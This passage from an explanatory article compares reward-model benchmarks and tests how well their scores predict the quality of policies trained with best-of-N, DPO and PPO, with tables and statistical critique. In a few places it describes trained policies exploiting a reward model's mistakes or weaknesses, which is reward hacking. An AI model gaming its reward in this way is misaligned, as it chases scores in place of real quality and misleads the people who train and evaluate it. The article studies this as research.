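| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
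| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, so users would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement over the starting policy, and two of those are Skywork models that scored above 92% on RewardBench.

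The best measures in PPE reach a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. Pairwise accuracy on the votes predicted the scores best, while agreement with the human ranking of 20 chatbots, measured by Spearman or Kendall correlation, barely predicted them. Training with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranks the chatbots almost perfectly, produced one of the weakest policies, as one would expect if errors on individual pairs don't cancel out in training.

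Nine reward models are very few for estimating a correlation. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.95 around the estimate of 0.77, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. The estimate is probably also too high, because Frick and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of measures and types of prompt, and the highest of many uncertain correlations tends to overstate the true one. The figures in the table give a correlation of 0.71 for overall accuracy on the votes and 0.60 for the checkable answers.

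Much of the 0.71 correlation comes from the two Athene models, which lead on both the votes and the Arena scores. Among the other seven models, the correlation is 0.28. The experiment therefore gives little guidance for choosing among those seven, though this doesn't invalidate the Athene results. The downstream check of Personalized RewardBench uses only six reward models, so it is even more sensitive to any single one.

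Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena scores among these nine reward models. They had picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, so those scores varied little. Despite the negative correlation, a reward model that scores 60% might well train a worse policy than one that scores 90%. The result is a warning about using RewardBench to choose among the models that score highest on it.

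The conditions also favoured PPE. Its votes come from the same website as the votes on the trained policies, and most of the training prompts come from the same pool of 50,000 conversations as the benchmark's prompts. A benchmark drawn from other users or other kinds of prompt might have predicted the policies' results less well. The policies were also trained with DPO, an offline method, so they couldn't keep producing new answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, as they could with PPO. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to one starting model and one training method.

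A reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted the Arena scores slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because training can exploit a weakness in any one area. With only nine models, the difference could easily be chance, but the explanation fits the case of the reward model that overrates one bad answer.

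### Best-of-16 sampling and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a much larger set of reward models. The policy Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the researchers graded its highest-scoring ones as if they were the policy's only answers.

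The average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average result on the seven tests. Factuality had the highest correlation of the six domains, and the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tests directly measures the skills those two domains cover. That is a fair defence of including them, but it leaves their practical value untested here.

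With 113 reward models, sampling error is small. The correlation's 95% interval would be roughly 0.82 to 0.91 if the models were independent, but they aren't fully independent because many share a base model or training data. The correlation is also less surprising because picking the best of 16 answers is almost the same task as picking the best of four. An overrated answer also has far fewer chances to appear among 16 answers than among Wen and colleagues' 1,280.

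A high correlation across many models can also hide a weak one among the leaders. The 113 cover a wide range of scores, and Malik and colleagues had trained some reward models on reversed labels to obtain weak ones for comparison. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, a correlation $\rho$ in the full set becomes

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

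in a group whose benchmark scores are only $u$ times as spread out. Starting from 0.87, the correlation is 0.66 in a group with half the spread and 0.40 in a group with a quarter of it. Someone choosing between two reward models a few points apart is in the second position, and should expect far less guidance than 0.87 suggests.

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, and the best PPO run beat that. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 produced poor policies, so the benchmark did detect bad reward models. But among reward models that suited the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. With results this close, the order of these reward models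 depends largely on small differences between training runs.

The reward models with the highest benchmark scores often produced worse policies. Many of these reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu 3 family, which has the same base model but different later training. Reward models built on the Instruct version score up to 72.8% on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.7% for the best 8-billion-parameter ones built on Tulu, but policies trained with the Instruct-based reward models improved much less. The problem remained when the researchers repeated these runs with a smaller KL penalty.

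Mismatched prompts also lowered the results. Reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data did worse when PPO used prompts from the Tulu data, although this mattered less than the model's origin. Malik and colleagues found the same limitation in other benchmarks, which predicted best-of-N results well but PPO results poorly. They recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model family instead of downloading the model.

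The advice is sensible, but the experiment covers only one policy. All 17 reward models had to use that policy's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which excluded reward models built on Qwen or Gemma. The results therefore don't show whether reward models more distantly related to the policy would do even worse, or whether Llama-based reward models would be the better choice for a Llama Instruct policy, as the explanation predicts. Testing that would require pairing each of several policies with reward models from several families.

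Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and then began to exploit its reward model would be scored at its peak. This is reasonable for a developer who tests throughout training and stops in time, but it may hide differences in how long each reward model stays reliable during training.

### Accurate scores that barely vary

Razin and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts the results of PPO. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can then improve the policy faster. The speed of training depends on the *reward variance*, which is how far the scores of the policy's answers to a prompt spread around their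 average.

The reason lies in how PPO and related algorithms, called policy gradient methods, change the policy. A policy assigns each answer a number, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified case with one prompt, a fixed list of answers and no similarity between them. There, training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

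$$\pi(y)\left(r(y)-\bar{r}\right)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the policy's answers. An answer gains only if it scores above average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often. When all scores are close to the average, nothing moves much.

Suppose a policy can write a good, a fair or a poor answer, and two hypothetical reward models, Flat and Bold, score all three. Flat ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Bold exaggerates the differences and ranks the poor answer above the fair one.

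| | Policy's probability | True quality | Flat's score | Bold's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Poor answer | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | | 0.0002 | 0.13 |
| Initial change in the good answer's logit | | | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Initial rise in true quality | | | 0.002 | 0.023 |

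At the start of training, true quality rises more than 11 times as fast with Bold as with Flat, although Bold gets one of the three pairs wrong. A KL penalty limits Flat further, because its tiny score differences outweigh the penalty only for small moves away from the starting policy. With a penalty of 0.05, as in Malik and colleagues' main PPO runs, even unlimited training with Flat would raise the good answer's probability only from 20% to 32%, while with Bold it would approach 100%.

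In the example, multiplying Flat's scores by 23 gives both reward models the same variance, and true quality then rises about twice as fast with Flat as with Bold. But a single multiplier doesn't help when a reward model separates answers widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Rescaling each prompt separately would fix that, though it would also enlarge meaningless score gaps, such as one between two equally good answers to a question about the colours of the rainbow.

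Variance also depends on the policy, so a leaderboard can't give a single value that holds for every policy. If a policy writes the fair answer 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time, the variance of Bold's scores falls from 0.13 to 0.01. This might partly explain why reward models that score well on a benchmark don't suit every policy, including the mismatched ones in Malik and colleagues' experiment. But a reward model from another family could also make more ranking errors on the policy's answers, so this explanation of their result isn't established.

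Accuracy determines whether the policy moves in the right direction, and variance affects how fast it moves. High variance is not good in itself, because a reward model that assigned large scores at random would also have high variance, and the policy would learn nothing useful from it.

### When a wrong score helps

Shang and colleagues show that some errors can speed up training. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% of the time and a poor one otherwise, the average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's logit then rises at a rate of 0.284 and the best answer's at only 0.016, because the policy writes the mediocre answer more often.

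As training continues, the policy comes to give mostly the mediocre answer. The average reward approaches 0.8, the best answer becomes even rarer, and the policy may barely change for a very long time. If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, that answer's logit no longer rises, and the best answer becomes more likely from the start of training. A benchmark that compared the mediocre answer with a poor one would count this score as a mistake.

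The theory sorts errors by their effect on the policy:

- An error is usually harmless if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average, or if the policy almost never writes it.
- It can help if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that would otherwise attract the policy.
- It does harm if a bad answer scores highest, and it can also slow training if a bad but common answer scores merely above average.

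These results assume a much simpler policy than a language model. When the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning the mediocre one may not prevent a model from learning the best one, and may even help. But Shang and colleagues found the same kind of trap when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting rules. If one rule was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each rule could leave the model following only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. In other cases half points worked and the stricter reward failed, so giving mediocre answers a low score doesn't always solve the problem.

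From this theory they derived a new way to score a benchmark item, *harm-aware accuracy*. As well as the usual wins, it counts any item on which every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt:

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\left\{r(x,y^+),\; \bar{r}(x)\right\}$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen answer, the $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones, and $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of answers sampled from the policy. An item whose chosen answer scores 2 and whose rejected answer scores 3 is normally a loss, but it becomes a win if the policy's own answers average 4, because training would push the policy away from both the chosen and the rejected answer. Another variant gives more weight to items whose answers the policy is likely to write.

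To test these measures, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, repeating every combination three times. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and RLOO, a policy gradient method that needs less computation than PPO. ArmoRM, which was not among the 13, stood in for human preferences.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy and led to a better choice of reward model. Weighting by the policy's probabilities didn't help consistently. But even the best correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so none of these correlations is clearly different from zero on its own. The main evidence for harm-aware accuracy is that its advantage recurred with different policies, another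 set of prompts, another golden model, and a GPT model as the judge.

Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy. If a strong policy's answers outscore everything in an old benchmark, every reward model gets close to 100%, whether or not it can tell good answers from bad. The measure is therefore most informative when the benchmark's answers are about as good as the policy's. It also needs fresh samples from each policy, so a public leaderboard couldn't give one figure for everyone.

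The correlations below 0.4 come from tests on prompts that the policies also trained on. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement markedly less well. Shang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks often don't cover the prompts and answers that matter in a particular training run. These policies were trained to score highly with ArmoRM on UltraFeedback's prompts, which is a different task from most of RewardBench 2. Being very good at spotting a forbidden letter, for example, might not help a reward model with that task.

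Wen and colleagues had already found a milder form of this problem. Accuracy predicted PPO results less well as they replaced or reworded more of the test prompts, though rewording made little difference for best-of-N sampling. Their correlation of about 0.6 for PPO is well above any that Shang and colleagues found, even though both groups used a reward model in place of people. This is probably because the two groups chose different kinds of reward models to test. Wen and colleagues' ten had the same architecture and differed only in how many training labels were reversed, so accuracy captured most of the differences between them. The 13 that Shang and colleagues used came from different developers, and could also differ in the size of their score gaps, which answers they overrated and how well they suited each policy.

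## Why the same reward models rank differently on different benchmarks

One of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scores 88.9% on RewardBench, 72.6% on RewardBench 2 and 63.2% on PPE's Arena votes. Most reward models show a similar drop. The design of the benchmarks explains much of it, but not why two reward models rank in a different order from one benchmark to the next, which matters more to someone choosing between them.

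### The benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | What sets the label | Answers per item | Chance level | Ties and contested items | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | The way the pair was built, plus a hand check | 2 | 50% | People removed pairs with two wrong answers | Small bugs, polished answers to the wrong question |
| RM-Bench | Correctness | 3 right, 3 wrong | 50% | No right answer competes with another | Small errors, often in the more elaborate answer |
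| PPE, votes | One website visitor | 2 | 50% | Accuracy leaves out declared ties but not other disagreement | Similar answers, differing tastes |
| PPE, checkable answers | A program | 2, or up to 32 | 50% for pairs | Every label has a definite check | Mistakes that the same model made unprompted |
| RMB | GPT-4 Turbo's ratings | 2, or at least 3 | 50%, or at most 33% | Pairs with close ratings stay in | Small differences in quality across 49 scenarios |
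| DeepResearch RewardBench | Judge models, plus a human check | 2 to 4 | 25% to 50% | Annotators discussed disputed items and dropped unsettled ones | Long reports with similar scores |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly correctness | 4, more in Ties | 25%, except in Ties | Factual items on which two judges differed are gone; Ties accepts many right answers | Strict rules, mathematics, subtle false statements |
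| Personalized RewardBench | One user's list of wishes | 2 | 50% | The list decides | The reward model doesn't see the list |

Some of the benchmarks in the table overlap. Malik and colleagues point out that RM-Bench and reWordBench draw on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench. A reward model that handles those prompts well has an advantage on all three.

### From 89% to 63%

The step from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 is mostly a change of format. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for best-of-four items, a reward model that wins 87% of pairs puts the right answer first in about 73% of groups of four. The scores of 88.9% and 72.6% could therefore come from items of almost equal difficulty. (The match is only approximate, because the Ties domain has its own scoring rule.)

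The votes have the same chance level as RewardBench, so the fall to 63.2% needs another cause. If random label errors were the whole explanation, the label-noise formula would require a third of the votes to be wrong. That is more than the data allow. Another reward model matches 79.8% of the votes, which would be very unlikely if a third of them were random errors. With 20% of the votes wrong, a measured accuracy of 63.2% corresponds to a true accuracy of 72%. Noise then explains about 9 of the 26 points between RewardBench and the votes. The other 17 come from pairs that this reward model finds harder to order. (If the model that scores 79.8% had seen some of the votes in training, noise could explain more.)

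A real change in the order of two reward models needs a cause that affects them differently, such as a skill that only one benchmark tests or a preference for a certain style. A lower chance level or random label errors should put the weaker model ahead only by luck.

### Correlations of 0.89 to 0.98

Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on five benchmarks and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 for every pair. On these figures, the benchmarks look almost interchangeable.

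Three of the 17 models are very weak ones that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences. The weakest gets 6.1% on RewardBench 2 and 21.9% on RewardBench, far below chance on both. Any reasonable benchmark would put these models last, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation however the other models rank. The next table gives the correlations recomputed from the published scores of the other 14.

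| Benchmarks compared | All 17 models | Without the three weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench and PPE's checkable answers | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE's checkable answers | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| RewardBench and RM-Bench | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| RewardBench and PPE's checkable answers | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| PPE's checkable answers and PPE's votes | 0.93 | 0.63 |
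| RM-Bench and PPE's votes | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE's votes | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| RewardBench and PPE's votes | 0.94 | 0.26 |

All four correlations with the votes fall steeply. Even the 0.46 correlation drops to 0.14 without one model, which scores 49.8% on RewardBench 2.

The original figures, which include the three weak models, still show that the benchmarks can separate broken reward models from working ones. Leaving the weak models out narrows the range of scores, which would by itself lower a correlation of 0.89 to about 0.57. Sampling error in the votes lowers it only slightly more, since the 14 remaining models range from 59.5% to 63.5% and each score has a standard error of about half a point. With only 14 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.46 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the link between RewardBench 2 and the votes might be strong or absent among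 working reward models.

The 17 models are also similar, sharing two sets of training data and a few closely related base models. The results that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports for other developers' models look different. Its main table includes eight earlier open reward models. Six of them appear here, along with two of Skywork AI's newer models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | PPE checkable | PPE votes | RMB |
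|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 70.2 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 70.5 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 95.0 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 67.6 | 75.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 62.9 | 62.5 | 62.2 | 66.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 72.1 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
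| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 71.3 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 74.4 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 74.5 |

Among the eight earlier models, the rank correlation between RewardBench and RM-Bench is only 0.17, compared with 0.98 among the 17. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the votes is 0.92, much higher than the 0.46 above. Eight models are too few to establish either figure, but these differences show that the correlation between two benchmarks depends on how the reward models in the sample differ.

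*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models and finds that a rise on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% brings no consistent gain on other benchmarks. For example, LDL-Reward, a 27-billion-parameter model with a modified training loss, scores 0.7 points higher than Skywork's Gemma model on RewardBench and 3.4 points higher on RM-Bench, but 2.8 points lower on RewardBench 2. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data, so the top 20 may represent only a few independent attempts.

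### Changing only the training data

Two of Malik and colleagues' 17 models isolate the effect of preference data. Both start from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and train for one pass through the data at the same learning rate, but one uses the Tulu preferences and the other uses Skywork's. The sample also includes two pairs of models with identical listed settings, which show how much scores vary when nothing is deliberately changed.

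| Benchmark | Tulu data (%) | Skywork data (%) | Difference (points) | Largest difference between repeated runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8 | 87.1 | +8.3 | 0.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 | 65.8 | +5.8 | 1.1 |
| RM-Bench | 66.9 | 66.1 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 60.8 | 59.5 | −1.3 | 2.0 |
| PPE, votes | 63.5 | 61.0 | −2.5 | 0.2 |

Skywork's data does clearly better on both versions of RewardBench and clearly worse on the votes. The differences on RM-Bench and the checkable answers are no larger than the differences between repeated runs, so they could be due to chance.

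On RewardBench 2, the model's gain comes mainly from Focus and Safety, which test skills it learned from its training data. The first RewardBench tests much the same skills, but PPE's votes hardly test them, because Frick and colleagues removed harmful conversations and nobody deliberately added off-topic answers.

Choosing a reward model's training data to suit a benchmark can have the same effect, even if no test items are copied. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores agree less for other developers' models than for the models they trained themselves. They suggested that other developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

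### A 27-billion and a 0.6-billion-parameter model

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, two models from the same company rank differently depending on the benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B by 9 points on RewardBench and 14 on RewardBench 2. The 0.6B model scores higher on the other five benchmarks, even though the 27B model has 45 times as many parameters.

Format and label noise don't explain why the rankings differ. The small model leads by 6.4 points on PPE's checkable answers, even though these have clean labels and the same chance level as RewardBench.

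Much of the difference in rankings comes from the models' different skills. On RewardBench 2, the large model leads by 48 points on Ties, 19 on Factuality and 12 each on Safety and Focus, while the small model leads by 4 in mathematics and 3 on precise instructions. Ties and Factuality together make up four-fifths of the overall gap. Both scores also rise steeply with size in Skywork's newer series. Between the 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 versions, Ties rises from 34.0% to 72.9% and Factuality from 58.2% to 79.8%, while mathematics gains only 5 points. Factuality is probably low in very small models because they store too few facts to detect false statements.

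Style matters on RM-Bench:

| Comparison | Gemma 27B (%) | Qwen3 0.6B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (the right answer is more elaborate) | 88.9 | 90.3 |
| Normal (styles match) | 71.9 | 78.0 |
| Hard (the wrong answer is more elaborate) | 42.1 | 54.8 |

Almost two-thirds of the small model's lead comes from the hard comparisons. The small model is less easily swayed by length and formatting, and it also finds more errors when the styles match.

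Overlap between training and test data is harder to rule out, because some of the public data behind the newer series may resemble the benchmarks. Its developers also tracked six benchmarks while they built the dataset. Choices that raised those six scores would have favoured the new series everywhere except on RewardBench 2, which didn't exist yet. Size explains the small model's low score on RewardBench 2 better than this tuning does, because the small model also does badly on RewardBench, which was one of the six, and the 4-billion-parameter version scores about the same as the old Gemma model on RewardBench 2 (75.5% to 75.3%). A lack of the data behind the old model's success doesn't explain the low score either, because the new pipeline started from that same dataset.

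One of the five wins, the small model's 1.1-point lead on JudgeBench, may be due to chance. The benchmark's published percentages fit subsets of 154, 98, 56 and 42 questions, and each model's score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. On the votes, the small model's 1.7-point lead is about two and a half standard errors, even when the two models' scores are treated as coming from separate samples.

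The average over the seven test sets hides these differences, with the large model at 71.2% and the small one at 70.9%. Someone who needs a reward model that catches factual errors should choose a different one from someone who needs a model that doesn't favor responses just because they have headings.

### Better scores without less social bias

Some properties of a reward model fall outside all of these benchmarks. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned existing datasets on safety, morality, ethics and social bias into preference pairs and tested 27 models on them. They could compare the results with RewardBench scores for 24 of the models, and those scores ranged from 47.8% to 95.0%.

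Their main test of stereotypes uses StereoSet. Each item has a short context that can continue with a stereotype, with its opposite or with something unrelated. In an invented example, "The girl joined the club" might continue with "She is gentle", "She is fierce" or "Bread is cheap". No answer is correct, so instead of accuracy the researchers report log-odds. If a model scores the anti-stereotype higher in a share $p$ of pairs, the log-odds are

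$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is zero when the model favours neither side overall.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 gets −0.04 over all 2,123 pairs and looks neutral. Converted back into percentages, its results by topic are not:

| Topic | Pairs | Anti-stereotype scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57 |
| Profession | 827 | 42 |
| Gender | 242 | 36 |
| Religion | 78 | 60 |
| All | 2,123 | 49 |

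Opposite leanings cancel out in the total. Favouring stereotypes is common among the highly ranked models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied five of them closely and found that all five favour the gender stereotype and four also favour stereotypes about professions.

The next table shows how closely each measure follows RewardBench scores across the 24 models.

| Measure | Rank correlation with RewardBench |
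|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Size of gender bias on WinoGender | −0.09 |

Across the 24 models, higher RewardBench scores went with fewer racial and religious stereotypes but not with less gender bias, where the correlation was −0.37. That correlation doesn't show that better reward models are more sexist, because 11 of the models are DPO models, which mostly score near zero on gender, and the correlation among the 13 purpose-built reward models is 0.18. The positive correlations for race and religion disappear when models are compared only within the same family of base models, so the base model probably predicts stereotypes better than the RewardBench score does.

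Tests of the same bias can also give different results. WinoGender changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 favours neither men nor women there, but on StereoSet it scores the gender stereotype higher in two-thirds of pairs, the largest share among the five models. InternLM2-7B-Reward avoids stereotypes most strongly of the five, but it also scores an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotype in 56% of pairs, which would count as a success on a benchmark that rewarded only avoiding stereotypes.

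The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of dataset. On one set of everyday moral judgments, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B picked the acceptable action in 39.4% of pairs, the lowest share of the five models. When the prompt included an instruction, its share rose to 99.6%, the highest of the five. InternLM2 also stopped preferring irrelevant sentences when the prompt was more explicit.

What counts as a good StereoSet result is debatable. Ghazaryan and Dönmez count a preference for the anti-stereotype as avoiding bias, but if "gentle" and "fierce" are equally good continuations, the pair is ambiguous and an ideal reward model would score them about the same. By that standard, 60% on religion also departs from neutrality. Log-odds also ignore the size of the gap between the two scores, so a reward model that separates them slightly can look as biased as one that separates them widely.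 Ghazaryan and Dönmez ignored the size because each reward model has its own scale. They didn't train any policies, so the effect of these preferences on a chatbot remains untested.

### Labelling only the sharpest disagreements

If most reward models agree on most pairs, a fixed benchmark spends many of its labels on items that don't separate them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, label only the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. The method has five steps:

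1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six well-known tests, reworded to make memorised answers less useful. Five language models, drawn from a set of 20, answer each prompt.
2. Have every reward model score every answer, then rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each two reward models $A$ and $B$, find the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy.
4. Ask a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, which answer is better. If only one of the two reward models agrees with it, that model wins the point.
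5. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the wins to get a single ranking.

With $s_A$ and $s_B$ as the rescaled scores, the discrepancy for answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ is

$$D = \Big|\big[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)\big]-\big[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

One prompt is about what will happen if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, a gap of 0.588. ArmoRM scores them 0.596 and 0.745, a gap of −0.149. The discrepancy between the two gaps is 0.737, so the pair goes to the judge, which picks the longer answer, as ArmoRM did.

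Ten reward models form 45 pairings, so at ten labels per pairing the contest needs 450 labels. Labelling every pair of answers to the 1,000 prompts would take 10,000, so Luo and colleagues report a 95.5% reduction. The number of labels the contest needs grows roughly with the square of the number of reward models, regardless of how many prompts are in the pool. With 46 or more models, the contest would need more labels than labelling every pair of answers once.

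The rankings were stable. In five runs with new prompts and new answers, most models kept the same place or moved by one. Using five answer pairs per pairing of models gave nearly the same order as using 100. Ten randomly chosen answer pairs per pairing gave much less consistent rankings, but this comparison favors the method. A random answer pair can test all ten reward models at once, so 450 random labels would give each model 450 items, not the 90 it gets when each label is used for only one pairing. Luo and colleagues don't report a comparison in which all ten models share the random labels.

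The results hardly resemble those of RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | Place among the ten | Agreement with the judge (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6 | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9 | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 5 | 48.3 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1 | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6 | 78.4 |
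| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

Of these ten reward models, the one that scores highest on RewardBench 2 comes last here, with a win rate of 24.9%. The win rate measures how often a model wins its largest disagreements with the other models in this group. When two models disagree and the judge has to pick a side, one wins and the other loses, so the average over all ten must be near 50% (it is 49.9%). A win rate below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model judges answers worse than a coin flip would.

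### Informative or merely ambiguous?

Two reward models can disagree sharply because one has made a bad mistake, or because the answers differ in a way that people also disagree about. The formula for $D$ can't distinguish these cases. It can even select a pair on which one of the reward models has almost no preference. In a published example about the light that hot metals give off, ArmoRM separates the answers by 0.673 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B by 0.097. If the answers are about equally good, the second model is nearly right, but the judge must pick a winner, and the model loses a full point if it slightly prefers the other answer.

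The best evidence that the selected pairs are not merely ambiguous comes from a check of 200 of them. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority of three language researchers on 94.5% of these pairs, and with two other judge models on 95% and 96%. If people were evenly split on each pair, its agreement with the researchers would have been about 50%. If the judge always picked the more popular answer and every pair divided people in the same proportion, 94.5% agreement would mean that about 86% of people preferred that answer. Two people would then agree 76% of the time, near the top of the range for ordinary preference data.

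The five cases that Luo and colleagues print count against the method, though. None was decided by a factual error. Both answers about lemmings correctly explain that mass suicide is a myth, and the judge chose the fuller one. Two answers to a multiple-choice question give the same option and differ in layout. For a Women's Day poem, the judge preferred free verse to rhyme. For a question about hot metals, it preferred a table of colours to a list of wavelengths, although the question was about wavelengths. The cases are consistent with Luo and colleagues' description of the newer Skywork models as biased against comprehensive answers. They are equally consistent with the judge and the three researchers sharing a preference for long, well-formatted answers, which would also produce high agreement.

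Ranking the models by agreement with Arena votes reverses the order. The contest's winner matches only 56.6% of the votes in PPE, or 63.6% in its retrained version, while the last-place model matches 77.3%. The last-place model is newer and may owe part of its score to training data that resembles those votes. A reward model could also be right on most pairs but badly wrong on a few extreme ones, which are the only ones that enter this contest. In that case, the contest result would be a useful warning to anyone planning to train a policy.

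Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 pairs chosen in this way and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. But the six domain scores they list average 58.0%, so the gain would be 1.2 points under the benchmark's usual weights. They don't report results for a model trained on 4,500 random pairs, so it is unclear whether the way they chose the pairs helped.

The results would be easier to interpret if several people judged each pair and could call it a draw. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may be unable to name a better answer, but their instructions allow only "1" or "2". With this small change, clear disagreements over right and wrong could count towards the ranking, and the poems could be left out.
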